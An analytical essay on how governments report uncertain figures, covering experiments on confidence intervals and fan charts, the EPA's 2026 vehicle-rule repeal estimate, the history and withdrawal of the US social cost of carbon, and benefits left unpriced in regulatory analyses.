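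People's reactions also depend on the reason for the uncertainty. Reviews that Stedtnitz and colleagues cite found that people react worst when experts disagree, and often don't react badly to limited data or ordinary measurement error. Findings on whether people act on uncertain information are more mixed. In one experiment, seeing a range made people less willing to take environmental action, but in another, uncertainty in a weather forecast led people to take more suitable precautions.

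Stedtnitz and colleagues tested whether giving a range also protects trust when the result later proves worse than the estimate. In December 2020 they surveyed 2,165 UK residents about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Participants saw an estimate of either its effectiveness or safety, and some also saw a confidence interval, with or without an explanation. Later in the survey, everyone in the comparison learned that the vaccine had done worse than the estimate, with a result at the pessimistic end of the interval.

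At first, the interval did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only clear drawback was that the interval with an explanation lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen an interval were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. For safety, the difference was similar but not quite statistically significant.

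The weaker result for safety involved very small risks. The update tripled the estimated risk of serious side effects, from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36 percent of the people who had seen only the original estimate said the vaccine was as safe as they had expected. The researchers suggest that the two risks may have seemed much the same. If people read other small probabilities this way, adding a range to the estimate may have little effect on them in either direction.

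The sample was more educated and more liberal than the population, and the British public was already fairly willing to be vaccinated. The design also guaranteed that the interval contained the outcome, so a government whose interval proved too narrow could not count on the same protection.

The most recent evidence is from the Bank of England, which has long published its inflation forecasts as fan charts. A fan chart shows the most likely path as a line, with shaded bands around it for less likely outcomes. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank stop using them. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with alternatives such as dot plots, box plots and a speedometer-style dial.

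The researchers first tested the charts on 300 members of the public and 75 experts, who included central bank staff, financial journalists and economics students. Every format conveyed the central forecast about equally well. But when asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, the public gave correct answers 50 percentage points more often with the fan chart than with a line alone. A chart with only upper and lower limits improved on the line by 17 points, although one answer the researchers counted as wrong was defensible.

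Half the public thought the line alone showed little uncertainty, though it contained no information about uncertainty. The experts were far more likely to see that they could not tell how uncertain the forecast was. An official who removes a range to keep things simple may therefore lead many people to think the forecast is precise.

The second part of the experiment examined how people responded when a forecast was wrong. The researchers collected about 1,600 sets of responses from the British public. Participants predicted inflation in an imaginary economy, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and revised their predictions. They then learned that the bank's forecast had been wrong and revised their predictions again.

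At first, people who saw the fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw the line. After a miss that moved inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the fan chart kept people closer to that forecast, by 0.05 points on average and by 0.25 points after a large upward miss. McMahon and colleagues call this insurance for the bank's credibility. They write that the benefit persists after the bank issues a new forecast, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by then.

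This experiment measured how closely people followed a forecast, which is related to trust but differs from it because people may follow a forecast when they have no better one. The participants were also too confident in their own predictions. When asked for a range that would almost certainly contain the true figure, between 65 and 75 percent of them gave one narrower than the middle half of past outcomes. Fan charts with 90 percent bands widened these ranges a little, and charts with 70 percent bands had smaller and less consistent effects.

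These experiments weaken the argument that governments must hide uncertainty for the public's sake, at least when they can express it in numbers. None of them tested whether a minister trusts her own economists less when they give her a range. The 75 experts in the Bank of England's experiment answered questions about reading charts, not about trust.

### The $1.3 trillion repeal

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding that such emissions endanger public health. The government announced that this would save $1.3 trillion. The highest estimate of the repeal's costs in the agency's own analysis was more than $1.4 trillion, mostly because people would spend more on fuel and running their cars.

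*EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* (Tsai, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank, describes four scenarios in the EPA's analysis. The baseline used the government's standard oil price projection of about $75 a barrel, counted fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life, and gave a net loss of $180bn. One of the other scenarios assumed an oil price of $47 a barrel, another counted only the first two and a half years of fuel costs, and the third did both.

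Counting only two and a half years turned the $180bn loss into a $790bn gain, a change of $970bn. Adding the low oil price then raised the gain by only about $130bn, to nearly $920bn.

The EPA stopped at two and a half years because car buyers seem to give little weight to later fuel costs. Tsai replies that buyers still have to pay those costs. In his example, a car saves $100 a year in fuel for eight years, which is worth about $600 today at a discount rate of 7 percent. A typical buyer might pay only $130 extra for it, but would still get all eight years of savings.

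The EPA's approach would make more sense if efficient cars had drawbacks, such as worse performance, that explained buyers' reluctance to pay for them. But according to Tsai, the research the agency relied on had accounted for performance and higher vehicle prices, and still found that stricter standards had made the public $83bn better off. Tsai opposes the repeal and favors a carbon price, but his objection to the calculation does not depend on his views about climate policy.

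Variance neglect is a poor explanation for the announcement, because the agency had calculated the alternatives itself. No rule required the $1.3 trillion figure either, since Circular A-4 calls for costs as well as benefits. Officials may have believed that two and a half years was the right period, which would explain why they preferred the $790bn gain to the $180bn loss, but not why they announced $1.3 trillion. That figure is larger than the net gain in even the most favorable scenario, so it must leave out at least some of the costs.

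The government most likely chose the figure that made the strongest case for the repeal. One announcement is not enough to establish how often this happens, and supporters of regulation face the same temptation. Once the figure is in the headlines, the other causes can add to its influence. Readers who first hear "$1.3 trillion" may keep their own estimates close to it when they later learn about the costs.

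A rule that fixed in advance which figure an agency must announce would make this harder. It could require the net result of the baseline scenario, which here would have been a loss of $180bn. But everyone may come to treat the required figure as certain. An agency can reduce that risk by publishing the range next to the figure, as OMB did in its 2003 press release, and the experiments give little reason to think the public would object.

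## The social cost of carbon in government decisions

For most of the years from 2010 to 2025, the White House gave American agencies values for the social cost of carbon, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, so they could look up the cost of climate damage instead of estimating it. To calculate a rule's climate benefit, an agency multiplied the emissions the rule would prevent each year by that year's value, discounted the results to the present, and added them up. At the main value in use in 2021, preventing 10 million tonnes of emissions in 2030 counted as a benefit of $620m before discounting.

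Successive governments changed their estimates of the social cost of carbon from as little as $1 a tonne in 2019 to as much as $380 in 2023. Changes this large make it possible to see what caused them and to ask whether they affected any decisions.

### From one tonne to a dollar figure

The Obama administration convened an interagency working group in 2009 because agencies had been using very different values. For the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010), the group combined three existing models, called DICE, PAGE and FUND. The calculation has four steps:

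1. The analyst projects population, economic output and emissions, and then makes a second projection with slightly more carbon dioxide in one year.
2. The model converts both projections into concentrations of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the concentrations into temperatures. The result depends heavily on climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the concentration doubles.
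3. A damage function converts the temperatures into losses of money, for example from poorer harvests, illness and flooded property.
4. The analyst takes the extra damage in each future year, discounts it to the present, adds up the years, and divides by the number of extra tonnes.

The three models differ most at the third step. In PAGE, the share of economic output lost to damage depends on the temperature. In FUND, damage also depends on how fast the temperature is rising, and in DICE, warming reduces investment as well as consumption. The group ran all three models with the same scenarios, discount rates and distribution of climate sensitivity, and gave the models equal weight. It left everything else as the modelers had built it, so many of the judgments about damages were still theirs.

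The fourth step, discounting, can affect the estimate more than the other three. To discount damage that occurs in 100 years, the analyst divides it by (1 + the discount rate) raised to the power of 100. Damage of $1,000 is then worth about $138 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52 at 3 percent and $1.15 at 7 percent. The same damage counts about 120 times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent, even if the climate projections are identical.

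The group intended its values for rules with a small effect on global emissions. It declined to say whether they suited a policy large enough to change the world's emissions path, under which each further tonne avoided might prevent less damage than the one before.

### What moved the official value

Agencies began to use a social cost of carbon regularly in 2008, after a federal appeals court ruled that the value of cutting emissions was not zero. At first each agency chose its own figures. In one rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the EPA published preliminary figures of $40 and $68.

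The table shows the official values since then for a tonne emitted in 2030. All are in 2020 dollars except the 2019 values, which are in 2016 dollars and may be for a tonne emitted in a different year.

| Year issued | Average value per tonne, with discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $12 (5%), $40 (3%), $61 (2.5%) | Worldwide |
| 2013 | $19 (5%), $62 (3%), $89 (2.5%) | Worldwide |
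| 2019 | $1 (7%), $8 (3%) | United States |
| 2021 | $19 (5%), $62 (3%), $89 (2.5%) | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $140 (2.5%) to $380 (1.5%) | Worldwide |
| 2025 | No official value | |

The *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2013) raised the value at a 3 percent discount rate by about half. The increase came from newer versions of the DICE, PAGE and FUND models, since the working group kept its discount rates and continued to count damage worldwide.

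In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which calls for discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and a focus on effects inside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that the EPA used models and assumptions similar to the group's, but that the value for 2019 fell from $62 to about $8 at the same 3 percent rate. Most of that drop must therefore come from leaving out damage abroad. Raising the rate to 7 percent cut the 2019 value further, to $1.

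There are reasonable arguments for and against counting damage abroad. In most regulatory analyses, American agencies count only effects on Americans, and officials seem to do the same in decisions about trade and defense. The working group replied that harm abroad reaches Americans through trade, migration and political instability, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. If every country counted only the damage within its borders, most of the harm from each tonne would also go uncounted.

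President Biden revived the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases in January 2021 and gave it 30 days to issue interim values. Its *Social Cost of Carbon, Methane, and Nitrous Oxide* (2021) reinstated the earlier values, adjusted only for inflation. The group thought these were probably too low, partly because newer research supported lower discount rates. But it needed values agencies could use at once, and the old ones had already been through public comment. According to the National Law Review's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric* (2025), a federal court in Louisiana struck down the administration's use of these values, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

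The group had planned a full update by January 2022. Instead, the EPA published new values in 2023, using new models, a new method of discounting over long periods, and discount rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent.

The lower discount rates raised the value more than the new models and discounting method did, by a factor of roughly 2.4 compared with 1.6. Leaving out damage abroad had earlier changed it by a larger factor than either. Under the old models, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent takes the value from $62 to $89. Switching to the new models and method at 2.5 percent takes it to $140. Lowering the rate again, to 2 percent, takes it to $233 in one of the EPA's three new models, which Austin Gae and Kevin Dayaratna of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have rerun.

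### Four values, read as one

The working group's 2021 estimates rest on 150,000 model results for each discount rate. The group reduced these to four values for each year of emissions: the averages at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent, and the 95th percentile at 3 percent, which it included to represent the upper tail. For emissions in 2020, the values were $14, $51, $76 and $152.

In 2010 the group called the average at 3 percent the "central value", and in the next sentence stressed the importance of considering the full range. Later researchers and officials usually cited only the central value, which was $21 a tonne for 2010 emissions, and left out the other three estimates of $5, $35 and $65. When the White House withdrew the 2023 values, E&E News also reduced them to a single figure, $190 per ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

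Suppose a rule would cost $60 for each tonne of emissions it prevents in 2020 and would have no other benefits. The rule fails a cost-benefit test if the social cost of carbon is $14 or $51 a tonne, and passes if it is $76 or $152. An official who sees only the central value of $51 learns that the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $9 a tonne, but not that the rule would pass at a discount rate of 2.5 percent instead of 3. Seeing all four values lets the official consider which discount rate is right.

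The three averages differ only in the discount rate, so they are not a range in the usual sense. Nobody can say that $14 is less probable than $51, since the disagreement is partly about how much weight future people should get. Taking the middle value settles that disagreement by picking whichever result falls between the other two. The group did this even more plainly with the interim values of 2009, when it chose $19 as its central value because it lay between $5 and $33, the results at discount rates of about 5 and 3 percent.

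Readers who see only the central value also miss most of the tail. In Gae and Dayaratna's run of the EPA's newer model at a 2 percent discount rate, the median for 2030 is $160, the average is $233 and the 95th percentile is $763. The average does partly reflect the worst outcomes, which is why it is well above the median.

The group told agencies to consider all four values, but if one alternative has the greatest net benefits at $51 and another at $76, an agency has to settle on a value before it can choose between them by net benefits. Using a single figure here seems to reflect a rule's need for one more than variance neglect, although a reader who saw only "$51" may well have become too confident in it.

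### Whether the figure changed decisions

In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (2015), Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz looked for the figure's effect on real policies by searching for every major federal rule between May 2008 and April 2013 that put a value on carbon dioxide emissions. The 36 rules with usable estimates came from the EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation and contained 53 separate benefit-cost analyses. More than half of the policies were energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors.

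At a discount rate of 3 percent, removing the value of the emissions did not change whether any of the 53 policies had positive or negative net benefits. Fifty had positive net benefits, and the other three, which limited hazardous pollutants, had negative ones. Among those 50, carbon dioxide accounted for 14 percent of net benefits on average, although the share reached 70 percent in one case.

Even the three rules that were explicitly about climate change passed the cost-benefit test without the social cost of carbon. All three set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and drivers' fuel savings were enough to cover the costs. This result depends on counting those savings, as did the sign of the EPA's baseline result for its 2026 vehicle repeal. When Hahn and Ritz set fuel savings to zero in the seven analyses that included them, counting carbon dioxide reductions changed the sign of the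 net benefits in one. It also changed the sign in all three of the EPA's longer projections, which assumed that the vehicle standards would stay in place until 2050, an assumption Hahn and Ritz consider unrealistic.

Including the social cost of carbon can make a policy stricter even if the policy would pass without it, so they also compared the alternatives within each rule. Only 43 policies had enough information for this comparison. In 12 of them, a different alternative had the greatest net benefits once the value of emissions was included, and the agency chose that alternative in six of these cases.

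To estimate how many decisions the social cost of carbon affected, Hahn and Ritz first calculated how much ranking first raised an alternative's chance of being chosen. Agencies chose the top-ranked alternative in 25 of the 43 cases, or 58 percent. There were 4.7 alternatives on average, so each of the others had about an 11 percent chance. Ranking first therefore seemed to add 47 percentage points. The social cost of carbon had put a new alternative first in 12 of the 43 cases, or 28 percent. Multiplying 28 percent by 47 percent suggests that it affected about 13 percent of decisions, or roughly one in eight.

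Hahn and Ritz call this estimate crude. It assumes that agencies choose an alternative because it ranks first. If analysts sometimes write the analysis to favor an option the agency already prefers, one in eight is too high. Hahn and Ritz searched the documents for passages that treated carbon dioxide as decisive and found none, but as with the Report Card, officials may have used a figure without saying so. The data on alternatives come mostly from the Department of Energy, because the other two agencies published enough information for only a third of their rules.

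The sample ends just as the higher values of 2013 came into use. Higher values would have turned few policies' net benefits from negative to positive, since almost all were already positive, but they might have changed more of the rankings. The sample also contains no limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is a more serious gap. Such limits don't bring the fuel savings that justified the vehicle standards, so they are likely to depend more on the value placed on emissions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first Trump administration's low values played a role in several rules that repealed or weakened earlier ones. The social cost of carbon may therefore have mattered more for undoing rules than for the rules Hahn and Ritz studied.

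They also wondered why the government had adopted a figure that made so little difference. They suggest, among other explanations, that it let the executive branch appear to act on climate change, and that Congress could accept it because it changed little. That would be symbolic use, but they have no direct evidence for it. Officials may instead have thought that a known harm belonged in the analysis, or expected the values to rise.

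### The withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14154 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates, and gave the EPA 60 days to issue guidance that would consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from all federal permits and rules. The order's criticisms, quoted in an EPA news release, include "a poor basis in empirical science" and "politicization". Trump also argued that using the figure made American energy less competitive, which shifted market share to less efficient foreign producers and did more harm to the environment. This argument is about the effects of strict rules, and it would apply to them even if no one had put a price on carbon.

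On May 5, 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, announced in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. Under the guidance, agencies should consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and then only to the minimum extent required. Clark expected cases needing a monetary value to be "few to none". Where appeals courts have required agencies to count tonnes of emissions, agencies may do so but should not convert them into dollars. If an appeals court requires a dollar value, agencies should ask the Department of Justice whether they can decline to follow the precedent.

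If the administration had objected only to the size of the figure, it could have gone back to its own values of $1 to $8. Clark's reason for having no figure was that the uncertainties are too great, and he listed eight, including future economic growth, population, technology and the choice of discount rate. The working group had acknowledged many of the same problems in 2010, but it published four values and concluded that they were provisional.

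Some items on Clark's list are less uncertain than others. He included whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, but even Gae and Dayaratna, who want the government to stop using the figure, accept that there is a scientific consensus that rising emissions contribute to warming. Clark's better argument was that officials would rely too much on "highly uncertain dollar figures" when they compared them with more certain costs. Vivalt and Coville's mixed evidence of variance neglect gives this some support, but their respondents did react to wider intervals, so publishing a range might have addressed the problem without removing the figure.

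The EPA applied the new policy the next month, when it proposed to repeal limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the regulatory impact analysis put no dollar value on the climate damage and did not otherwise address its economic effects. The analysis focused on the benefits of removing the limits.

The EPA finalized most of its repeal of the power plant carbon rules on September 14, 2026. The finalized part takes effect on November 16 and removes the requirements for existing plants and the strictest requirements for new gas plants, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026). The EPA also proposed removing the remaining greenhouse gas standards.

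In its fact sheet, EPA (2026) estimated that the final rule would save "up to $310 billion". Near the top, it expected its power plant actions to save "over $300 billion". The second figure also covers the new proposal, but the agency put that proposal's savings at only $370m over 20 years, so the fact sheet presented the upper end of essentially the same estimate as a minimum. Whether the repeal is worthwhile depends on how many extra tonnes of emissions it causes and what each tonne costs, and the savings figures include neither.

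### The dispute over the models

The critics include both supporters and opponents of strict climate policy. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT who supports taxing carbon, argued in 2013 that modelers have so much freedom in choosing inputs that they can get almost any result, and that the models give an illusion of precision. He was especially critical of damage functions, which he thought had little basis in theory or data.

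Gae and Dayaratna (2025), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, ran one of the EPA's 2023 models with damages ending in 2150 instead of 2300. They then ran it with two published distributions of climate sensitivity that are lower than the EPA's, one by Nic Lewis and one by John Christy and Richard McNider.

| Assumptions | Average value per tonne in 2030, at 2% |
|---|---|
| The EPA's | $233 |
| Damages end in 2150 | $81 |
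| Lewis's climate sensitivity | $97 |
| Christy and McNider's climate sensitivity | $18 |

The table supports the claim that the result depends on the assumptions, but all three changes push the value down. A higher climate sensitivity, or the addition of damages that the model leaves out, would presumably push it up. Ending the calculation in 2150 is also an odd response to uncertainty, because it treats all damage after that year as zero. Forecasts for the 23rd century are unreliable, but few people would defend a forecast of no damage.

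Gae and Dayaratna infer from these results that the government should not use the model for regulation. But each change on its own leaves the average above zero, and the results could equally support a lower value or a wider range.

Their complaint about access is stronger. They wanted to try other discount rates, which required re-estimating the damage functions, so they asked the EPA for the computer code. The agency referred them to an outside research group that had done the work on high-performance computers. Porter saw fixed methods as protection against arbitrary decisions, but they provide much less of it if an opponent with a technical staff cannot recalculate an official number under different assumptions.

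The disagreement over discount rates is about what to compare an emissions cut with. Gae and Dayaratna think it should be judged against other investments. They favor 7 percent because the New York Stock Exchange has returned roughly that much, after inflation, over two centuries. At that rate, $1.15 invested today becomes $1,000 in 100 years, so spending $50 now to prevent $1,000 of damage then would be a waste. The working group argued for lower rates based on how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and also wanted to consider the ethics of decisions that affect later generations.

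The investment argument is sound if someone invests the money and the people who suffer the damage receive the proceeds. Repealing a power plant rule doesn't set up a fund for them. The savings go to electricity companies and their customers, who may spend them. A high discount rate is easier to defend for a project that pays back the same people within a few decades, which describes most of what agencies regulate.

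Defenders of the figure say that an agency cannot avoid choosing a value. According to press coverage reposted in *carbon ostrich of climate change* (2025), the climate scientist Robert Kopp argued that the new policy in effect sets the social cost of carbon at zero, and the economist Michael Greenstone said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Leaving the damage out of a dollar total gives the same result as counting it as zero. The first major analysis under Clark's guidance did not discuss the damage at all, which makes it harder for him to argue that a missing value differs from zero because officials may still weigh emissions in words where the law requires it.

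### Climate policy without the figure

An economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates of the social cost of carbon now thinks that losing them could help climate policy. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, the economist agrees with the Trump administration that nobody can produce a meaningful value. The models include effects that are fairly easy to measure, such as heating and cooling costs, but omit migration and conflict because nobody can credibly predict them. They also apply past relationships between temperature and losses to future centuries, when people will have adapted in unknown ways.

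The Biden administration had defended its estimates as incomplete and probably too low. The economist answers that the figure isn't a reliable minimum, because it depends so much on extrapolation. Another objection is that the figure is unfair to poor people. It adds up what each person would pay to avoid the damage, and poor people can pay less, so the same loss counts for less when it happens to them. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to losses among the poor, but they disagree on how much more.

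The economist draws the opposite conclusion from the administration's, arguing that a harm can justify a policy even if nobody can price it, just as governments try to prevent nuclear war without an estimate of its cost. The economist also warns that politicians and judges can use a figure that changes with every reasonable change in assumptions to justify almost anything, and that false precision may damage trust in climate science. The official values changed by a factor of more than a hundred in about four years, which is consistent with the first warning. The article offers no evidence about how the public reacts, which the second warning would need.

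Hahn and Ritz's results suggest that agencies could manage without the social cost of carbon in rules on appliances and vehicles, as long as they count the energy savings. Losing it would be a bigger problem for power plant rules, where an agency has to show that the benefits justify large costs and avoided climate damage is one of the main benefits. Opponents could then point out that the agency has firm figures for the costs but only a written description of the climate benefits.

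In 2009 the British government stopped basing its appraisals on the social cost of carbon and began to derive the value of a tonne of carbon from its emissions targets. Officials said they made the change partly because the damage estimates were uncertain. Parliament had also made the targets legally binding in 2008.

Under such a system, analysts value carbon at the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet the target. Suppose the target requires a cut of 100 million tonnes. The cheapest measures can cut 40 million tonnes at £20 a tonne, the next cheapest can cut another 40 million at £60, and the remaining 20 million cost £100 a tonne. Analysts then value every tonne saved at £100. A ministry should go ahead with a scheme that saves emissions at £80 a tonne and reject one that costs £130, because the country can meet its target more cheaply without it.

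The British method avoids damage functions and centuries of discounting, but analysts still have to forecast the cost of technologies that may not exist yet. The resulting value reflects the cost of cutting emissions rather than the harm they cause. If the most expensive measures needed to meet the target fell to £70 a tonne, the official value would also fall to £70, although a tonne would do as much harm as before. Officials can use the value to find the cheapest way to meet a target, but not to judge whether the target is too strict or too lax. Parliament made that judgment when it passed the law. Congress has not set a binding national target, so an American agency using the British method would have nothing to derive the price from.

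## Effects left without a dollar value

When the White House withdrew the carbon figure, climate damage became one of many effects that agencies describe in words but do not give a dollar value. President Clinton's 1993 order calls such effects "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". But agencies cannot add a written description to a dollar total, so the totals leave these effects out, as do summaries that repeat only the totals. Critics worry that readers then treat the missing effects as worth nothing.

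It is easy to show that analyses leave effects out, but there is much less evidence on whether decision-makers ignore those effects.

### Kinds of missing effect

Suppose an agency is considering a limit on a chemical that factories release. The limit would cost $50m a year and save $30m a year in medical bills. The medical savings are a monetized effect, meaning that the analysis expresses them in money. On these two figures alone, the limit fails a cost-benefit test. The $30m could leave out several other things:

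- The chemical might harm unborn children, but nobody has studied this. The effect is unknown, and the analysis may not mention it at all.
- The agency expects 2,000 fewer cases of asthma a year but does not price them. It has quantified this effect without monetizing it.
- The agency's biologists expect fish to return to a nearby river but cannot estimate how many. The analysis describes this in words only, which makes it an unquantified effect.

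The limit's benefits in dollars fall $20m short of its cost, so they would cover it if preventing an asthma case were worth $10,000. No one can do the same calculation for the fish.

Leaving an effect without a dollar value is different from giving it no weight. Decision-makers choose how much weight to give an effect, and the document may not show their choice. Suppose an analysis describes an effect on fish without pricing it. An official gives that effect no weight if she would have made the same decision had the analysis not mentioned it, but she could also base her whole decision on it. A dollar value doesn't guarantee that an effect will count, either. The official carbon values of 2019 left out damage abroad, although economists had models that priced it.

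Benefits without a dollar value matter most when the monetized benefits are less than the costs. If the medical savings were $80m instead of $30m, they would exceed the cost of the limit without counting the asthma cases or the fish. Those effects could then only strengthen the case for a stricter limit.

### How often effects are missing

Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses of major EPA rules issued between 2002 and 2015. She chose the EPA because people usually consider it the best agency at this kind of analysis. In 80 percent of the analyses, the EPA left out at least one kind of benefit for lack of data, even though it called that benefit actually or potentially "important", "significant" or "substantial".

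This test relies on the agency's own adjectives, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to call the missing benefits substantial. The 80 percent is also a share of analyses, so it does not measure how much the missing benefits were worth. Some of the gaps were clearly large, though. In one example Sinden cites, a limit on arsenic in drinking water, the EPA gave no figures for five of the seven kinds of cancer associated with arsenic.

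*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) covers the major rules that all agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. According to Sinden's summary of the paper's counts, only two of 106 analyses fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 quantified no benefits. For more than 74 percent of the rules, the agency could not quantify at least one effect because of missing data, modeling difficulties or similar problems.

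Masur and Posner think agencies could have put a dollar value on at least some of the missing effects in most cases, but they suspect that officials sometimes prefer not to. A rule that fails its own cost-benefit test is embarrassing and may be easier to attack in court, and regulated companies can counter any published estimate with their own. An official can avoid both problems by calling a benefit unquantifiable. However, missing data is enough to explain many of the gaps.

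The most recent official count of rules with figures for costs, benefits, both or neither is for fiscal year 2023. In its annual report to Congress, the White House (2025) covers 58 rules from executive-branch agencies. It gives both costs and benefits for 19 of them (33 percent), benefits alone for one, and costs alone for ten. Eleven of the 30 rules with at least one of these figures (36.7 percent) therefore lacked the other. The remaining 28 rules had neither, which is less alarming because many of the rules in the report carry out spending programs such as Medicare.

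Of the eleven rules missing only one figure, ten lacked the one for benefits. The report's totals of $30.7bn to $49.0bn in annual benefits and $9.6bn to $11.9bn in costs cover only the 19 rules with both figures.

Coverage seems to have improved over the preceding years. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* found that the number of major rules with both figures rose steadily over four years while the number with neither fell. However, the total number of major rules also dropped, from 108 to 58.

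### Leaving out and ignoring

These studies show what is missing from the documents, but not whether officials ignored it. Some of Masur and Posner's own examples suggest that officials took it into account. The Department of Agriculture changed school lunches at an estimated cost of $3.189bn without putting a dollar value on any benefit, because it could not estimate the effect of better food on obesity and other health problems. The Department of Justice required prisons to do more to prevent rape, at an estimated cost of $468.5m a year, although it could not estimate how many rapes the measures would prevent. If officials had treated the missing benefits as zero, they would have had little reason to issue either rule, unless they thought the law required it.

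The examples show that benefits without a dollar value sometimes get a lot of weight. They cannot show how often this happens, because the data again leave out the proposals that agencies dropped.

Missing benefits may also make a rule too weak. The EPA estimated in 2014 that its proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants would have net benefits of $49bn to $84bn in 2030. That estimate left out several kinds of illness and death, and damage to plants and animals. The limits easily passed a cost-benefit test without these effects, but Masur and Posner point out that a full count might have justified stricter limits. They suspect that such gaps lead to too much regulation in some cases and too little in others.

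The best evidence that gaps in a total can matter to a decision comes from the EPA's 2017 effort to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. According to Sinden, the agency's new analysis cut the previous administration's benefit estimate by 85 to 90 percent by reclassifying benefits as unquantifiable, even though the agency had already quantified them. The monetized benefits then no longer exceeded the costs, so the new total supported repeal. Officials would have gained little from this change if they had expected every reader to give the reclassified benefits full weight.

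Outside groups also build totals from the incomplete figures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House report reveals tens of billions in new annual regulatory costs* adds up the estimated costs of rules from 2020 to 2022 that had no monetized benefits, for a total of $40.5bn a year. The institute, which wants less regulation, is entitled to count costs, but the total alone doesn't show what the rules do.

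Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, argues that leaving a value out gives a false sense that it is zero. This is plausible, but an experiment would test it better. Researchers could show different officials the same rule with one benefit given in dollars, as a count, in words, or not at all. If the officials who saw the benefit in words made the same choices as those who did not see it, her claim would be much better supported.

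### Two court cases

Judges have dealt with missing dollar values in opposite ways. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), a case about fuel economy standards for light trucks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration defended its decision to put no dollar value on reducing greenhouse gas emissions by noting that estimates varied widely. The appeals court accepted that they varied but said that the value was "certainly not zero", and held that failing to monetize the benefit was arbitrary and capricious.

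That reasoning would be a serious problem for any agency that gives no number because the range of estimates is wide. But other appeals courts do not have to follow it, and Masur and Posner describe such rulings as rare.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a rule limiting mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The rule would cost $9.6bn a year. The EPA had monetized only one benefit of reducing mercury: some children would have slightly higher IQs because their mothers had eaten less contaminated fish while pregnant. According to Sinden, the estimate counted only fish caught for recreation in American waters, which excluded most of the fish that pregnant women eat. It came to about $5m a year, or $1 of benefit for every $1,920 of cost.

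The EPA believed that mercury also causes memory loss, heart disease and harm to wildlife, among other things. It discussed these effects at length but did not give them a dollar value. Justice Antonin Scalia nonetheless wrote for the majority that it would not be rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits.

The EPA lost because it had decided that regulation was appropriate without considering the cost, and more complete figures for mercury would probably not have fixed that. Masur and Posner therefore seem to go too far in calling the lack of dollar figures fatal to the rule. Still, Scalia's comparison makes sense only if the harms without a dollar value are worth little, so it is one of the clearer signs that a powerful reader treated them that way.

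The rule also had large co-benefits, which are benefits from reducing something other than a rule's target. Equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, and the EPA estimated that the resulting health benefits were worth more than the rule's total cost. They did not save the rule, because the agency had not relied on them when it decided to regulate. When the EPA proposed to revise the rule under the first Trump administration, it left the co-benefits out of the net benefits, arguing that they should not count.

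### Clean air without a benefit figure

On January 12, 2026, the EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Reductions in fine particles alone account for about half the benefits of all federal regulations in OMB's annual tally, according to *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, a commentary in The Regulatory Review by Susan Dudley of George Washington University.

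The agency announced the change in a rule on new gas turbines, which power plants and data centers use. Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* that a stricter proposal from 2024 had come with an estimate of up to $670m in long-term health benefits. The final rule had no such estimate.

*Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026) describes how the EPA used to make these estimates. The agency ran an air-quality model with and without a rule to see how much pollution people would breathe. It then used large health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the rule would prevent. One of the two studies behind the 2024 turbine estimate followed 68.5 million people on Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Finally, the agency multiplied the number of avoided deaths by the value of a statistical life,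 about $12m in recent rules.

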